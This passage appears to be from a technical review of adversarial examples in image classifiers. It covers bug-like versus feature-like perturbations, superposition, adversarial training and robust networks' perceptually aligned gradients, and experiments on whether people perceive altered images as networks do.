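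Changes aimed at a named class sometimes showed features of that class. A Siamese cat changed toward "tiger" gained orange fur and stronger stripes, and a hen changed toward "cock" gained a larger, redder crest. Menn and colleagues report that for very different classes, such as a car and a snake, the features tend to cancel out because each network transforms the image differently. The same may well be true of cars and planes. Menn and colleagues suggest that such features partly explain the relabelling result, but that result included many pairs of unlike classes, for which they have no such evidence.

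Averaging also hides how little of the original object can be recognized in a single network's change. A separate network, given the changes themselves to classify, named the original object for 56 percent of the averaged changes but only 5.5 percent of those computed on one network, about the same as guessing.

### Changes that contain nothing of the class

Preetum Nakkiran showed in 2019 that a change can alter a network's label without using any non-robust feature. He searched for changes that alter one network's label but not the labels of separately trained networks. A new network trained on such images, with the target labels, learned almost nothing about real photographs. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment, the new network reached 11.3 percent accuracy in the random version and 7.8 percent in the shifted one. Ilyas and colleagues accept that such changes exist. Their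 experiment shows that the changes from a standard search contain useful patterns overall, but it doesn't rule out individual changes that contain none.

Crawford and colleagues call such an altered image an adversarial bug. To measure how much of a change is bug and how much is feature, they train four more copies of the attacked network, which differ only in their random starting values, and average the copies' outputs. They compare this average for the original and altered images using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of class probabilities, and divide the result by the typical distance between real images of the two classes. A score of 1 means that the copies' average output differs as much between the original car and the altered one as it typically does between a real car and a real plane. A score near 0 means that the change affects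 only the attacked network.

They checked the measure by flipping, cropping, slightly rotating and recolouring the altered images, as they had done with the training images. With a budget of 16 grey levels, 95.1 percent of the images from a standard search kept their target label. Only 3.9 percent of the images altered by Nakkiran's method did, and 85.7 percent went back to their original label, so these bugs are more fragile under such edits than a photograph of a plane is.

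They then ran a standard targeted search on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with different budgets and scored every change that succeeded:

| Budget (grey levels per value) | Test images still labelled correctly | Changes scoring below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| 3 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| 8 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

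With a budget of one grey level, more than half of the successful changes are bugs, meaning they barely affect the other copies. At eight levels, almost none are. Crawford and colleagues conclude that a bug often takes a smaller change than a non-robust feature does. A search for the smallest change that makes the network answer "plane" will therefore favour bugs wherever they take less change, so the smallest change may reveal the least about planes.

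The same caution applies to the relabelling experiment. Its L2 budget was 0.5, while the smallest changes Carlini and Wagner found for random targets on their own CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.33. A search with a fixed budget tends to use all of it, so many of the relabelled images were probably well inside the target region. Carlini and Wagner's smallest changes by L-infinity averaged about 3 grey levels, and at that budget roughly a third of Crawford and colleagues' changes score below 0.05. This fits an early finding by Szegedy and colleagues that their smallest changes to handwritten digits rarely fooled a second network until magnified.

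Part of the trend in the table may come from the measure itself. Any small change shifts the other copies' outputs less than a large one does, so a faint but real feature can also score near 0. Crawford and colleagues say bugs and features probably form a continuous range. The rows also cover different images, since one grey level is enough only for images already close to the boundary.

A search can avoid bugs by taking the other copies into account. Crawford and colleagues looked for the shortest change that followed the copies' gradients and still fooled the attacked network. It averaged 0.38 by L2, or about 3 grey levels by L-infinity, which is still very short. They also found that sharpness-aware minimization, which trains a network to keep performing well when its internal numbers shift slightly, reduced the share of changes scoring below 0.05 at one grey level from 51.4 to 9.2 percent.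 The shortest feature-based change stayed at 0.38. It seems possible to remove many of a network's bugs without altering the features it uses, which would make its smallest changes more informative.

### Features of other things

A change might also consist of real features of classes other than the target. Nelson Elhage and colleagues proposed this idea in 2022, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) develops it. Each layer of a network represents an image as a list of numbers, and a feature corresponds to a direction in the space of such lists. A layer with 500 numbers has room for only 500 directions at right angles to one another. But if each image contains few features, the network can store many more than 500 features by letting their directions overlap slightly, which is called superposition.

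The drawback is interference, because activating one feature slightly activates every feature whose direction overlaps with it. Suppose a "wing" feature has an overlap of 0.1 with each of 200 unrelated features. Raising one of these by 0.05 adds only 0.005 to "wing", and the network can learn to ignore amounts that small. Raising all 200 by that amount adds 1.0, which could be as much as a real wing would add. Ordinary photographs almost never activate so many of these features together, but a gradient search can find the combination, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. The change would look like noise because it mixes traces of 200 unrelated things.

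Gorton and Lewis first tested this in toy models that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then reconstruct them. The rarer each feature is in the data, the more features the model packs into the same space, which is called superposition. Models with more superposition were generally easier to disturb with small changes, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions. Training the models to withstand small changes also reduced superposition, and in one comparison the average interference between features was about half as large.

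In real networks, nobody can yet measure or adjust superposition directly. Gorton and Lewis used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. On ResNet18, an image classifier trained on ImageNet, these approximations were more accurate for robust versions of the network, as expected if robust networks have less superposition. Images altered by projected gradient descent also activated more features than normal images. In the last group of layers, the average rose from 126 to 351. A cruder single-step search hardly raised the number there.

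This fits the idea that a change works through many features at once. But an autoencoder may also need more features to describe any image unlike those it learned from, so the count isn't specific to superposition. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge they can't say how much superposition contributes in real networks. To explain the relabelling result, they suggest that the changes contain interfering combinations of mechanisms that are useful for real images. They don't test this, and it seems to require features to overlap in similar ways in separately trained networks.

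### Do unrelated networks find the target class?

Crawford and colleagues' extra copies had the same design and training images as the attacked network, so they could share patterns that a different kind of network would never learn. Yang and Zhou (2026) used a more independent test in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* They worked with contrastive encoders, such as OpenAI's CLIP, which learn to place an image close to its caption in a shared space. They searched for changes that raised an image's similarity to the name of a target class and lowered its similarity to the original class. They then used a standard ImageNet classifier, which had played no part in the search, to measure how much of the target the altered image contained.

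Their score is the rise in the target's logit relative to the other classes, minus the average rise for 16 other classes picked at random. For comparison, they blended photographs half and half with a real image of the target class, which gave a score of 5.37.

With a budget of 4 grey levels, which is larger than most of the smallest changes discussed above, all six encoders scored between 0.08 and 0.39. The judge found almost nothing of the target in these changes. At 64 levels, a quarter of the range from black to white, ordinary CLIP still scored only about 0.8, while robust versions of CLIP scored much higher, up to 5.24. None reached the reference score, but a second measurement of the half-and-half blends gave a lower score of 4.65, and two robust encoders exceeded that at 64 levels.

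These results don't contradict the relabelling experiment, which tested what new networks could learn from thousands of changes computed on classifiers. But they do show that a pattern can strongly match the target class for one network and barely match it for another that learned from different data. For ordinary CLIP, the images whose similarity to the target had risen most, as measured by the attacked network, contained no more of the target than the others, according to the judge. A stronger search raised the similarity further, but the judge detected no more of the target than before.

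## When does the change start to look like the target class?

For an ordinary network, the changes that relabel an image look like noise. In Yang and Zhou's tests, the changes contained much of the target class only when the network had been trained to be robust and they were allowed to be large.

### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the worst altered copy of each image instead. Mądry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the goal as

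minimise over θ: the average over all training images of [ max over r of L(θ, x + r, y) ],

where θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, L for the loss and r for any change within the budget. For CIFAR-10, their budget let each pixel value move by up to 8 of the 255 grey levels.

One training step on a photograph of a car goes like this:

1. Shift every pixel value by a random amount within the budget.
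2. Run projected gradient descent for seven steps, moving each value by 2 levels per step in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Keep the label "car" for the altered picture, and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss on it.

The next time the same photograph comes up, the search starts over, because the weights have changed and a different r may now be the worst. Step 3 treats r as fixed, even though the worst r depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, provided the search finds the true maximum. Real networks don't quite meet these conditions, but the worst-case loss still fell steadily during training.

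An ordinary network labelled 95.2 percent of normal CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but only 3.5 percent after a 20-step search with the same budget. The robust network labelled 87.3 percent correctly before the search and 45.8 percent after it. Small networks could end up giving every image the same label.

A linear classifier shows what this training does to the weights. The worst change to an image moves the score by the largest change allowed per input times the sum of the absolute weights. In the example with 3,072 weights of +0.01 or −0.01, a limit of 8 grey levels gives 0.0314 × 30.72, or 0.96, which is nearly twice the car's margin of 0.5. Adversarial training subtracts this amount from every margin. Each weight therefore reduces the margin in proportion to its size, and it helps only if its input is related to the label strongly enough to outweigh that reduction.

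*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) reports this threshold in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten 5s from 7s. Ordinary training gave some weight even to pixels that barely predicted the digit, while adversarial training gave none to pixels whose correlation with the digit was below a certain level. The absolute weights added up to 41.08 after ordinary training and 13.69 after adversarial training.

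### From noise to another animal

Tsipras and colleagues also ran the same search on the same test images with the same budget, and varied only the network. To get visible changes, they used much larger budgets than in training:

| Images | L2 budget in training | L2 budget of the change | The change, if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.5 | 4 | 36 grey levels per value |
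| CIFAR-10 | 0.314 | 4.7 | 22 grey levels per value |
| ImageNet animals in nine groups | 1 | 40 | 26 grey levels per value |

The search produced noisy versions of the original pictures on the ordinary networks, but pictures that could often pass for another class on the robust ones. Blending the original with the altered picture in different proportions gave a series of plausible intermediate images.

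These are not the smallest possible changes. The CIFAR-10 budget of 4.7 is about 14 times the average Carlini and Wagner found for random targets on an ordinary network, though it is less than the 7.7 needed to paint on a crude wing. The search also had no target class and only raised the loss, so a dog could turn into whichever other animal was easiest to reach.

In *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022) used an ordinary and a robust classifier to alter the same photographs towards the same named target classes. The robust classifier's changes had less noise and more features of the target class. Researchers say such a classifier has perceptually aligned gradients, meaning that following its gradient towards a class adds features that people associate with that class. Kawar and colleagues then used both classifiers to steer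 a diffusion model, a program that generates a picture by removing noise step by step. Human raters clearly preferred the pictures steered by the robust classifier.

The evidence from handwritten digits is more mixed. Mądry and colleagues show digits altered by up to 4 in L2 to mislead their robust network, and remark that the changes are large enough to mislead people too. But *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) reports that no network for this standard set of digits had label-changing perturbations that were both large and meaningful to people. Mądry's network was still easy to mislead with changes that were small in L2 or affected few pixels, and it confidently labelled unrecognisable images.

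The network's first layer may explain this. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and that those three cut off pixel values below a threshold. Digit images are mostly black and white, so this erases small changes to the background. The network can therefore withstand much of the change allowed in training without having learned any more about the shape of a 7. The gradient is also zero below the threshold, which may be why the gradient search missed smaller L2 changes.

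### One robust classifier as an image editor

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, turned photographs of horses into images of zebras. They trained a robust network to tell photographs of the two animals apart, with an L2 budget of 5. They then ran 80 steps of projected gradient descent from a photograph of a horse towards "zebra", with an L2 budget of 60, or about 39 grey levels per value in a picture of 224 by 224 pixels. This changed features that distinguish the two animals, such as stripes. The method also worked between apples and oranges and between summer and winter landscapes, on test images picked at random.

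The same search can also produce a picture from a random blur of colour. For each class, Santurkar and colleagues calculated the average training image and how the pixel values vary together. They drew a random blur with the same statistics, then turned it into a picture by taking sixty steps towards the class. The L2 budget was 40 for ImageNet and 30 for CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 budget is large enough to change every value by 138 grey levels, so it hardly restricts the search.

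Two scores measure the results. The Inception Score (higher is better) rises when another classifier labels the pictures confidently. The Fréchet Inception Distance (lower is better) compares the generated pictures as a group with real ones. BigGAN, in the table, is a network built to generate images.

| | Real images | BigGAN | Robust classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception Score, CIFAR-10 | 11.2 | 9.22 | 7.5 |
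| Inception Score, ImageNet | 331.9 | 233.1 | 259.0 |
| Fréchet Inception Distance, ImageNet | – | 7.4 | 36.0 |

On ImageNet, the robust classifier scores better than BigGAN on one measure and much worse on the other. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures are adversarial examples, which transfer between networks and so tend to make the scoring classifier overconfident. I would therefore trust the second measure more.

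A classifier can draw convincing class features without being accurate, as the ImageNet network did while labelling only 45 percent of images correctly. Even with robust training, the features may not belong to the object. When Santurkar and colleagues trained a horse-and-zebra network with an L-infinity budget instead of an L2 one, it apparently associated horses with blue sky, and attempts to turn zebras into horses failed.

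### Why do the changes look meaningful?

One explanation is that robust training suppresses non-robust features, so a change has to work on the features that remain. The review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) explains the aligned gradients this way. Tsipras and colleagues illustrate the idea with a model in which one strong feature is +1 for planes and −1 for cars, except in 5 percent of images. The model also has many weak features, each only slightly higher on average for planes than for cars.

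Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, which average +0.03 for planes and −0.03 for cars and vary between images with a standard deviation of 1. Each feature is nearly useless alone, but the mean of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so its sign gives the right class for 99.9 percent of images. A classifier trained in the ordinary way will rely on this mean. Yet adding 0.06 to every weak feature of the car images, a tiny change compared with the features' natural variation, makes them look exactly like planes to this classifier, and its accuracy on them drops to 0.1 percent.

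A classifier trained against changes of that size ignores the weak features and uses only the strong one. It labels 95 percent of images correctly, with or without the change. A change has to move the strong feature by 1 to alter the label, so it must act on the one thing that clearly distinguishes planes from cars. The model also explains why robust networks lose accuracy on normal images. Tsipras and colleagues prove that any classifier that is at least 99 percent accurate on this data is at most 19 percent accurate after the worst change.

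If this explanation is right, removing weak features by hand should also make a classifier robust. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the 5s and 7s in the ordinary way, using only the pixels most strongly related to the label. It was even more robust than the adversarially trained one. For deep networks, the closest test is Ilyas and colleagues' rebuilt training set. Ordinary training on this set produced a more robust network, although Crawford and colleagues found that the set still contained non-robust features.

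Another explanation starts from the thin sheet of natural photographs that Shamir and colleagues describe. Ordinary training only constrains the network's output on the sheet, so the gradient can point in almost any direction off the sheet. Kawar and colleagues cite a proof that a network's gradients can change arbitrarily without affecting its loss or accuracy. For example, adding a ripple with a height of 0.001 and a wavelength of 0.0006 to a logit never changes the logit by more than 0.001, but the ripple's slope reaches about 10, enough to outweigh the gradient of everything the network has learned.

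Adversarial training trains the network on images slightly off the sheet, in the directions where the loss rises fastest, with the same labels as the originals. This should flatten the network's response in those directions, leaving a gradient that points mostly along the sheet, towards other natural images. This fits Shamir and colleagues' results, in which the part of a change that lay along the sheet was the part that resembled the target class.

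The account also implies that other ways of flattening the response should work. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, penalised large gradients on natural images, without computing any altered images, and found this surprisingly effective at making networks robust. Tsipras and colleagues describe earlier work in which a similar penalty made targeted changes to digits and letters resemble the target. Ganz, Kawar and Elad, in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, mention findings that aligned gradients also occur in robust networks made without adversarial training and in networks trained with only small budgets.

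These tests don't separate the two explanations well. A gradient penalty would also weaken non-robust features, and many of these may lie off the sheet. The explanations differ mainly on whether real photographs contain the suppressed patterns, and the relabelling experiment suggests that at least some do.

Neither explanation implies that a robust network uses the same features as people. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019) describes robust training as imposing a human prior on features, because people also ignore tiny changes. But this prior rules out only some of the features that people don't use. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* cautions that claims of alignment with people rest mostly on visualisations. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), robust classifiers predicted individual people's choices no better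 than chance.

### Readable changes without much robustness

If robust networks have meaningful gradients, the converse might also be true, so that any network with meaningful gradients is robust. Ganz and colleagues developed a way to train directly for aligned gradients to test this. In *Ensemble everything everywhere*, Fort and Lakshminarayanan (2024) proposed that the converse is true and built a network without adversarial training to support the claim.

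Their network receives each picture at four resolutions together, from 32 by 32 pixels down to 4 by 4, with random noise, small shifts and slight changes of colour and contrast. It also makes a prediction from each of many layers, instead of only the last, and combines them with a rule that keeps a few overconfident predictions from determining the result. Using many layers should help because a change that makes the last layer predict "car" for a picture of a dog usually leaves the earlier layers predicting "dog".

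Large changes to this network's input are easy to interpret, as examples from CIFAR-100 show. This dataset is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes. When each value could change by up to 128 grey levels, an edge divided a pear into two apples, and a white cloud became the snow on a mountain. With a limit of 64 levels, parts of a bicycle frame became the body of a snake. An ordinary network and the leading robust network of the time also classified this network's picture of an apple, made from plain grey, as an apple. When those two networks were used to make apples, only the network used to make each one classified it as an apple.

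Fort and Lakshminarayanan reported that their best version correctly labelled about 72 percent of CIFAR-10 images and 48 percent of CIFAR-100 images after changes of up to 8 grey levels. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the network with the published code and tested it on 100 images. The standard searches left 61.8 percent of CIFAR-10 images correctly labelled, but better ones left only 10.9 percent. On CIFAR-100, the better searches reduced the figure from 47.9 to 13.6 percent.

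The random noise and the combining rule had made the loss so jagged that gradient searches got stuck. Zhang and colleagues replaced the rule with a plain average, averaged the gradient over many random draws, and applied the resulting changes to the original network. The first version of their paper reported wrong results because a bug, which Fort found, allowed changes ten times too large. In a 2025 thesis, *Rethinking Adversarial Examples*, Jabary tried a similar ensemble of layers and concluded that robustness without added drawbacks requires adversarial training.

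So a network can have meaningful gradients but very little robustness. Zhang and colleagues found changes of up to 8 levels, some of which were readable, such as one from cat to dog, and some of which were not. A search with a large budget can follow the broad slope of the loss towards a convincing apple even when much smaller, unreadable changes exist. A large, readable change is therefore weak evidence about what the smallest change contains.

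Fort and Lakshminarayanan also got recognisable pictures from ordinary networks by changing the search. They wrote the change as a sum of layers at every resolution from 1 by 1 to 224 by 224 pixels, and adjusted all the layers together. One pixel in a coarse layer covers many pixels of the picture, so its gradient is the sum of their gradients. In that sum, contributions that alternate in sign from pixel to pixel cancel, while those that have the same sign across a patch add up.

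One experiment used CLIP to search for a picture matching a text description, adding one technique at a time. A plain search gave pure noise. Adding random noise during the search gave a hint of structure, and adding random shifts gave recognisable buildings. Searching at all the resolutions as well made the picture completely clear. When the search targeted seven ordinary ImageNet classifiers at once, GPT-4 and Gemini correctly named the subject of all eight pictures tested. Ordinary networks evidently contain information about what their classes look like, even though the smallest changes that switch their answers don't show it.

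### Recognisable changes at small budgets

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues found that on a very robust network, even changes of up to 8 grey levels per value can alter what people see. Such a change has an L2 length of at most 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 picture, less than half the 4.7 that Tsipras and colleagues allowed.

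Bartoldson and colleagues' best network, trained on 500 million mostly synthetic images, labelled 93.68 percent of normal test images correctly. Its accuracy was 73.71 percent after a standard set of searches for small changes that cause a wrong label, a record in 2024 and far above the 45.8 percent of Mądry's network in 2017. The researchers predict from the results of many smaller networks that accuracy after such searches will level off at about 90 percent, however large the network and its training set become.

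To find out why, three members of the team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered images that the network got wrong. They counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. The other 727 images were invalid. In 39 percent of those (about 280), most of the people chose the same wrong class as the network. The rest no longer showed any clear object.

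Roughly one in nine of the network's errors was therefore a picture that now looked like another class to people as well. In almost three quarters of the errors, the original object was still recognisable. The predicted ceiling makes sense because a network that classifies pictures as people do should give some of the altered pictures a new label. Without the invalid images, the network's accuracy rises to 79.49 percent.

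Not all of these errors come from the changes. The network mislabels 6.32 percent of test images before anyone alters them, which accounts for about 630 of the 2,629, and some of those images are probably hard for people too. But the viewers' accuracy was on average 25 percent lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the changes made the objects harder to recognise. The exact shares are uncertain because there were only three viewers, all from the research team, and the images were only 32 by 32 pixels.

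## Do people see the changed image as the classifier does?

Bartoldson and colleagues used a small panel, but other researchers have asked dozens or hundreds of outside viewers what they see in altered images. The viewers' answers depend on which network produced the change, how large the change is, and what the viewers have to decide.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures, and asked them to guess those answers. In the first experiment, nearly 200 people saw 48 abstract patterns that AlexNet had labelled as familiar objects, such as a bagel or a pinwheel. For each pattern, they chose between AlexNet's label and a label taken at random from the other patterns. They picked AlexNet's label 74 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent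 expected from guessing.

Other experiments in the series used altered digits, photographs with a patch of visible noise in one corner, and objects with misleading textures. Zhou and Firestone mostly reported how many participants did better than chance. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, calculated the average agreement instead:

| Images | Labels to choose from | Agreement with the network | Guessing |
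|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract patterns | The network's label and a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | The network's first and second choices | 61.6% | 50% |
| Abstract patterns | All 48 labels | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Altered digits | The nine digits other than the original | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with noise in a corner | The network's label and a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Objects with misleading textures | The network's label and a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

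Participants had 48 labels to choose from, so matching AlexNet on two patterns counted as better than chance. About 88 percent of participants did better than chance, but none matched AlexNet on as many as half of the patterns. For the altered digits, which come closest to a smallest change, people did only slightly better than guessing, even after ruling out the original digit.

In one of their own experiments, Dujmović and colleagues showed people ten of the abstract patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people agreed with the network 49.8 percent of the time. When the wrong labels shared an obvious feature with the pattern, agreement fell to 28.5 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. For instance, a glowing orange curve could be a volcano, a lighter, a missile or a table lamp. The network chose "volcano" from 1,000 classes with more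 than 99 percent confidence. People apparently used colour and outline to rule out unlikely labels and guessed among the rest.

Zhou and Firestone had pointed out that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one, a distinction that accounts for much of this. A classifier cannot express the difference because it must always return one of its labels. Zhou and Firestone also doubted that people could find the new class in a faint change spread over every pixel. They thought this failure might reflect the limits of the eye, and so reveal little about how people tell one kind of object from another.

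### Brief glimpses and faint biases

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, looked for weaker effects by limiting how long people saw each picture. They computed targeted changes on ten ImageNet networks at once, so that the changes would not depend on any one network's quirks. They added a layer in front of each network that blurs the edges of the picture, much as the eye does. They changed each pixel value by up to 32 grey levels, which is easy to see but doesn't normally alter what people recognise when they have time to look.

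The 38 participants saw each picture for about a fifteenth of a second, followed by a burst of high-contrast patterns to cut short further processing. They then chose between two classes: cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage. As a control, the researchers added the same changes upside down. The upright changes fooled two networks that had not been used to find them 57 to 89 percent of the time, while the upside-down ones altered fewer than 1.5 percent of those networks' labels.

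People made more mistakes when the change was the right way up. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports that the error rate rose by 4 to 9 percentage points in an experiment with the same design, classes and numbers of participants.

More mistakes could simply mean that the change had hidden something important. Elsayed and colleagues therefore also removed the correct answer. They might alter a picture of a plane towards "dog", for example, and ask whether it showed a cat or a dog. People chose the target more often than chance in all three groups, so the change had pushed them in a particular direction. (This experiment used a slightly larger limit of 40 levels.)

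Veerabadran and colleagues dropped the time limit and used much smaller changes, from 2 to 16 grey levels. In their most telling experiment, 389 people each saw two copies of the same photograph side by side, with one altered towards, say, "cat" and the other towards "truck". The photograph might show something else, such as an omelette. In some blocks people had to pick the more cat-like copy, and in others the more truck-like one. They picked the copy that the networks would have chosen 55 to 57% of the time. Since their preference depended on the question, they can't simply have been choosing the sharper picture.

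At 2 grey levels, people chose the expected copy 52 percent of the time, while a network not used in the search chose it 85.3 percent of the time. Even at 16 levels, people made relatively few errors when classifying a single altered picture. The changes therefore contain something of the target class that people can respond to, but it seldom changes how they classify the picture.

The network's design also made a difference. Another experiment asked people to compare changes from a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over the picture, with changes from a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of it directly. The two networks were almost equally accurate, but people found the self-attention network's changes more like the target class. Those changes followed the edges of objects more closely, and people tended to prefer whichever change had the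 stronger edges.

### Changes from robust networks

The effects are far larger when the changes come from a robust network. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) took ImageNet photographs of nine kinds of animal: dogs, cats, frogs, turtles, birds, primates, fish, crabs and insects. They altered the photographs by projected gradient descent on four versions of one network design, one trained normally and three trained adversarially with L2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10.

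The largest changes in the main comparison had an L2 length of 30. Spread evenly over a picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a change of that length would shift each value by about 20 grey levels. The distance between two ImageNet photographs is typically about 130, more than four times that length. Random noise of length 30 doesn't affect which animal people report.

The 119 participants, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a blank screen for another 200. Nine buttons then appeared in random positions, and participants had unlimited time to choose one. Some trials showed only a blue circle or triangle. The researchers used mistakes on these trials to estimate how often each person answered without paying attention, and corrected the results for this.

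In one experiment, the change only had to move the network away from the correct animal. Changes of length 30 from the network trained with a budget of 3 moved about 90 percent of people's answers away from the original animal. Changes of the same length from the ordinary network had almost no effect.

The other experiment changed each photograph toward each of the eight remaining animals in turn. With a robust network's changes, people chose the intended animal about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for random clicking. The ordinary network's changes again failed to steer people. Gaziv and colleagues also blended each photograph with a real picture of the target animal and cut the resulting change back to the same length, but this didn't steer people either. Making a dog look like a bird evidently takes a much smaller change with a robust network than with fading in a photograph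 of a bird.

Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference to these results. The original photograph didn't have to come from the same collection either. People chose the target 51 percent of the time when the originals were pictures of the same animals from another source, and 55 percent when they were arbitrary photographs from the internet. The figure was 70 percent when the starting image was random noise, although for some animals the resulting pictures were unconvincing. The targets were always animals, so the experiment doesn't show how well a change from car to plane would work.

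Gaziv and colleagues call these nearby images "wormholes", because a small change in pixels leads people to see a very different category. They take the gap between 90 and 60 percent to suggest that a picture usually has wormholes to several other categories, but not always to all of them. Their figures are lower bounds, since a network that resembled people more closely might reveal changes that this one missed.

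People also needed a larger change than the robust network did. To make the comparison fair, the researchers tested a second copy of the network, which was trained from a different random start and not used in the search. People made errors at the same rate as this copy only when the change was about twice as large. A robust network's smallest change will therefore often produce a picture that people still place in the original class.

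The kind of robust training also affects how well a network can steer people. The network trained with a budget of 1 was much less effective, and networks trained with an L-infinity budget were significantly less effective than those trained with an L2 budget.

### Pictures on which robust networks disagree

Even if changes computed on a robust network also work on people, the network and people may draw the line between two classes in different places. As an invented example, suppose a picture has only two features: u, which measures how wing-like its shapes are, and v, which measures how blue its background is. The network labels the picture "plane" when u + v is more than 1, while a person calls it a plane only when u alone is more than 1.

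A car on a grey road starts at (0, 0), where the first coordinate measures wings and the second blueness. The network weighs the two equally, so the search raises both together. The network's label changes at (0.5, 0.5), after a change of length 0.71. The person's answer changes at (1, 1), after a change of length 1.41, so the same change works on the person at twice the size, much as in the experiment with animals. Yet the network mistakes a car under a brilliant blue sky, at (0, 1.5), for a plane, and fails to recognise a plane against an orange sunset, at (1.2, −0.5), while the person labels both correctly.

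A transfer experiment follows a path determined by the network and counts as a success if the path eventually crosses both the network's class boundary and people's. Testing whether the two boundaries coincide requires pictures that lie between them.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Itay Reznik and three colleagues, uses controversial stimuli, which are images that two classifiers confidently place in different classes. Earlier work by Tal Golan, one of the four, applied this method to handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 by adjusting pixels directly. When an ordinary network disagreed with a robust one, people tended to agree with the robust one. But when two robust networks disagreed, the image was often unrecognisable, so people's answers revealed little about where they draw the line between two kinds of object.

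The new study avoids this problem by searching only among pictures that BigGAN, the image generator, can produce. Suppose that the first network should answer "race car" and the second "military plane". The search then minimises

−log p₁(race car) − log p₂(military plane),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two networks assign to these classes. The sum approaches zero only if both networks are nearly certain of their different answers. An evolutionary search adjusts 130 numbers that control BigGAN's output, by trying 22 candidates per round and moving towards the better ones.

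The researchers used four robust ImageNet networks, which form six pairs. The eight classes were race cars, military planes, indigo birds, tailed frogs, golden retrievers, lions, container ships and garbage trucks. There were three pictures for each combination of a network pair and an ordered pair of classes, or 1,008 in all. Sixty people judged 168 pictures each, so every picture received ten judgements. For each picture, they chose between the two networks' labels, with no time limit, and reported how confident they were.

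| Who predicts a person's choice? | On which pictures? | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Each of the four networks | Those made to separate it from another network | 48.6–51.3% |
| The majority of the other nine viewers | The same pictures | 85.0–86.8% |
| Each of the four networks | Those made with the other three networks | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on average | All pictures | 67.3% |
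| One other viewer, on average | All pictures | 81.3% |

Even on pictures that all ten viewers placed in the same class, the four networks matched people only 45.3 to 54.5 percent of the time, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the disagreement. The networks did no better when people said they were certain of their answers. When the researchers took the strength of each network's preference into account, the two convolutional networks showed a weak correspondence with people.

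Because of how the pictures were selected, the average over the four networks in the first row has to be about 50 percent, however closely they resemble people in general. On every picture, the two networks give opposite answers and the person must choose one of them, so exactly one network matches the person. The experiment could still have shown that one network matched people and the others didn't. In a simulation where the viewers' choices followed one network's probabilities, that network reached 85.5 to 87.9 percent, but with real viewers none of the four stood out.

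Selecting the examples also hides how common such disagreements are. Even if two networks agreed with people on 99 percent of BigGAN's pictures, a search could find 1,008 examples in the remaining 1 percent. The result shows that a search can find pictures on which people agree and a given robust network is wrong, but the 50 percent is not an error rate for ordinary photographs.

The 17 further networks give a better idea of the general difference, because the design allowed them to agree with people on every picture. They still matched an individual person 14 percentage points less often than another person did. The comparison isn't entirely even, because nobody can search for pictures that two people disagree on in the same way. Networks with similar training probably share some mistakes, so a picture chosen because two of them disagree on it may well be hard for a third.

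Much of the disagreement seems specific to individual networks, since each did better on pictures designed to make the others disagree. Reznik's team compares this to images that match for one network but not for people or other networks.

Adversarial training may explain the rest. These networks were trained to keep their labels when each pixel value moved by up to 4 grey levels from a training photograph. That training didn't constrain where a boundary should run farther out, and BigGAN's pictures could fall outside that range. Among the 17 networks, neither size nor accuracy, with or without an attack, was detectably related to agreement with people. All 17 had L-infinity training, which Gaziv and colleagues found less effective for steering people. Networks with L2 training might agree with people more often.

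### Between a duck and a rabbit

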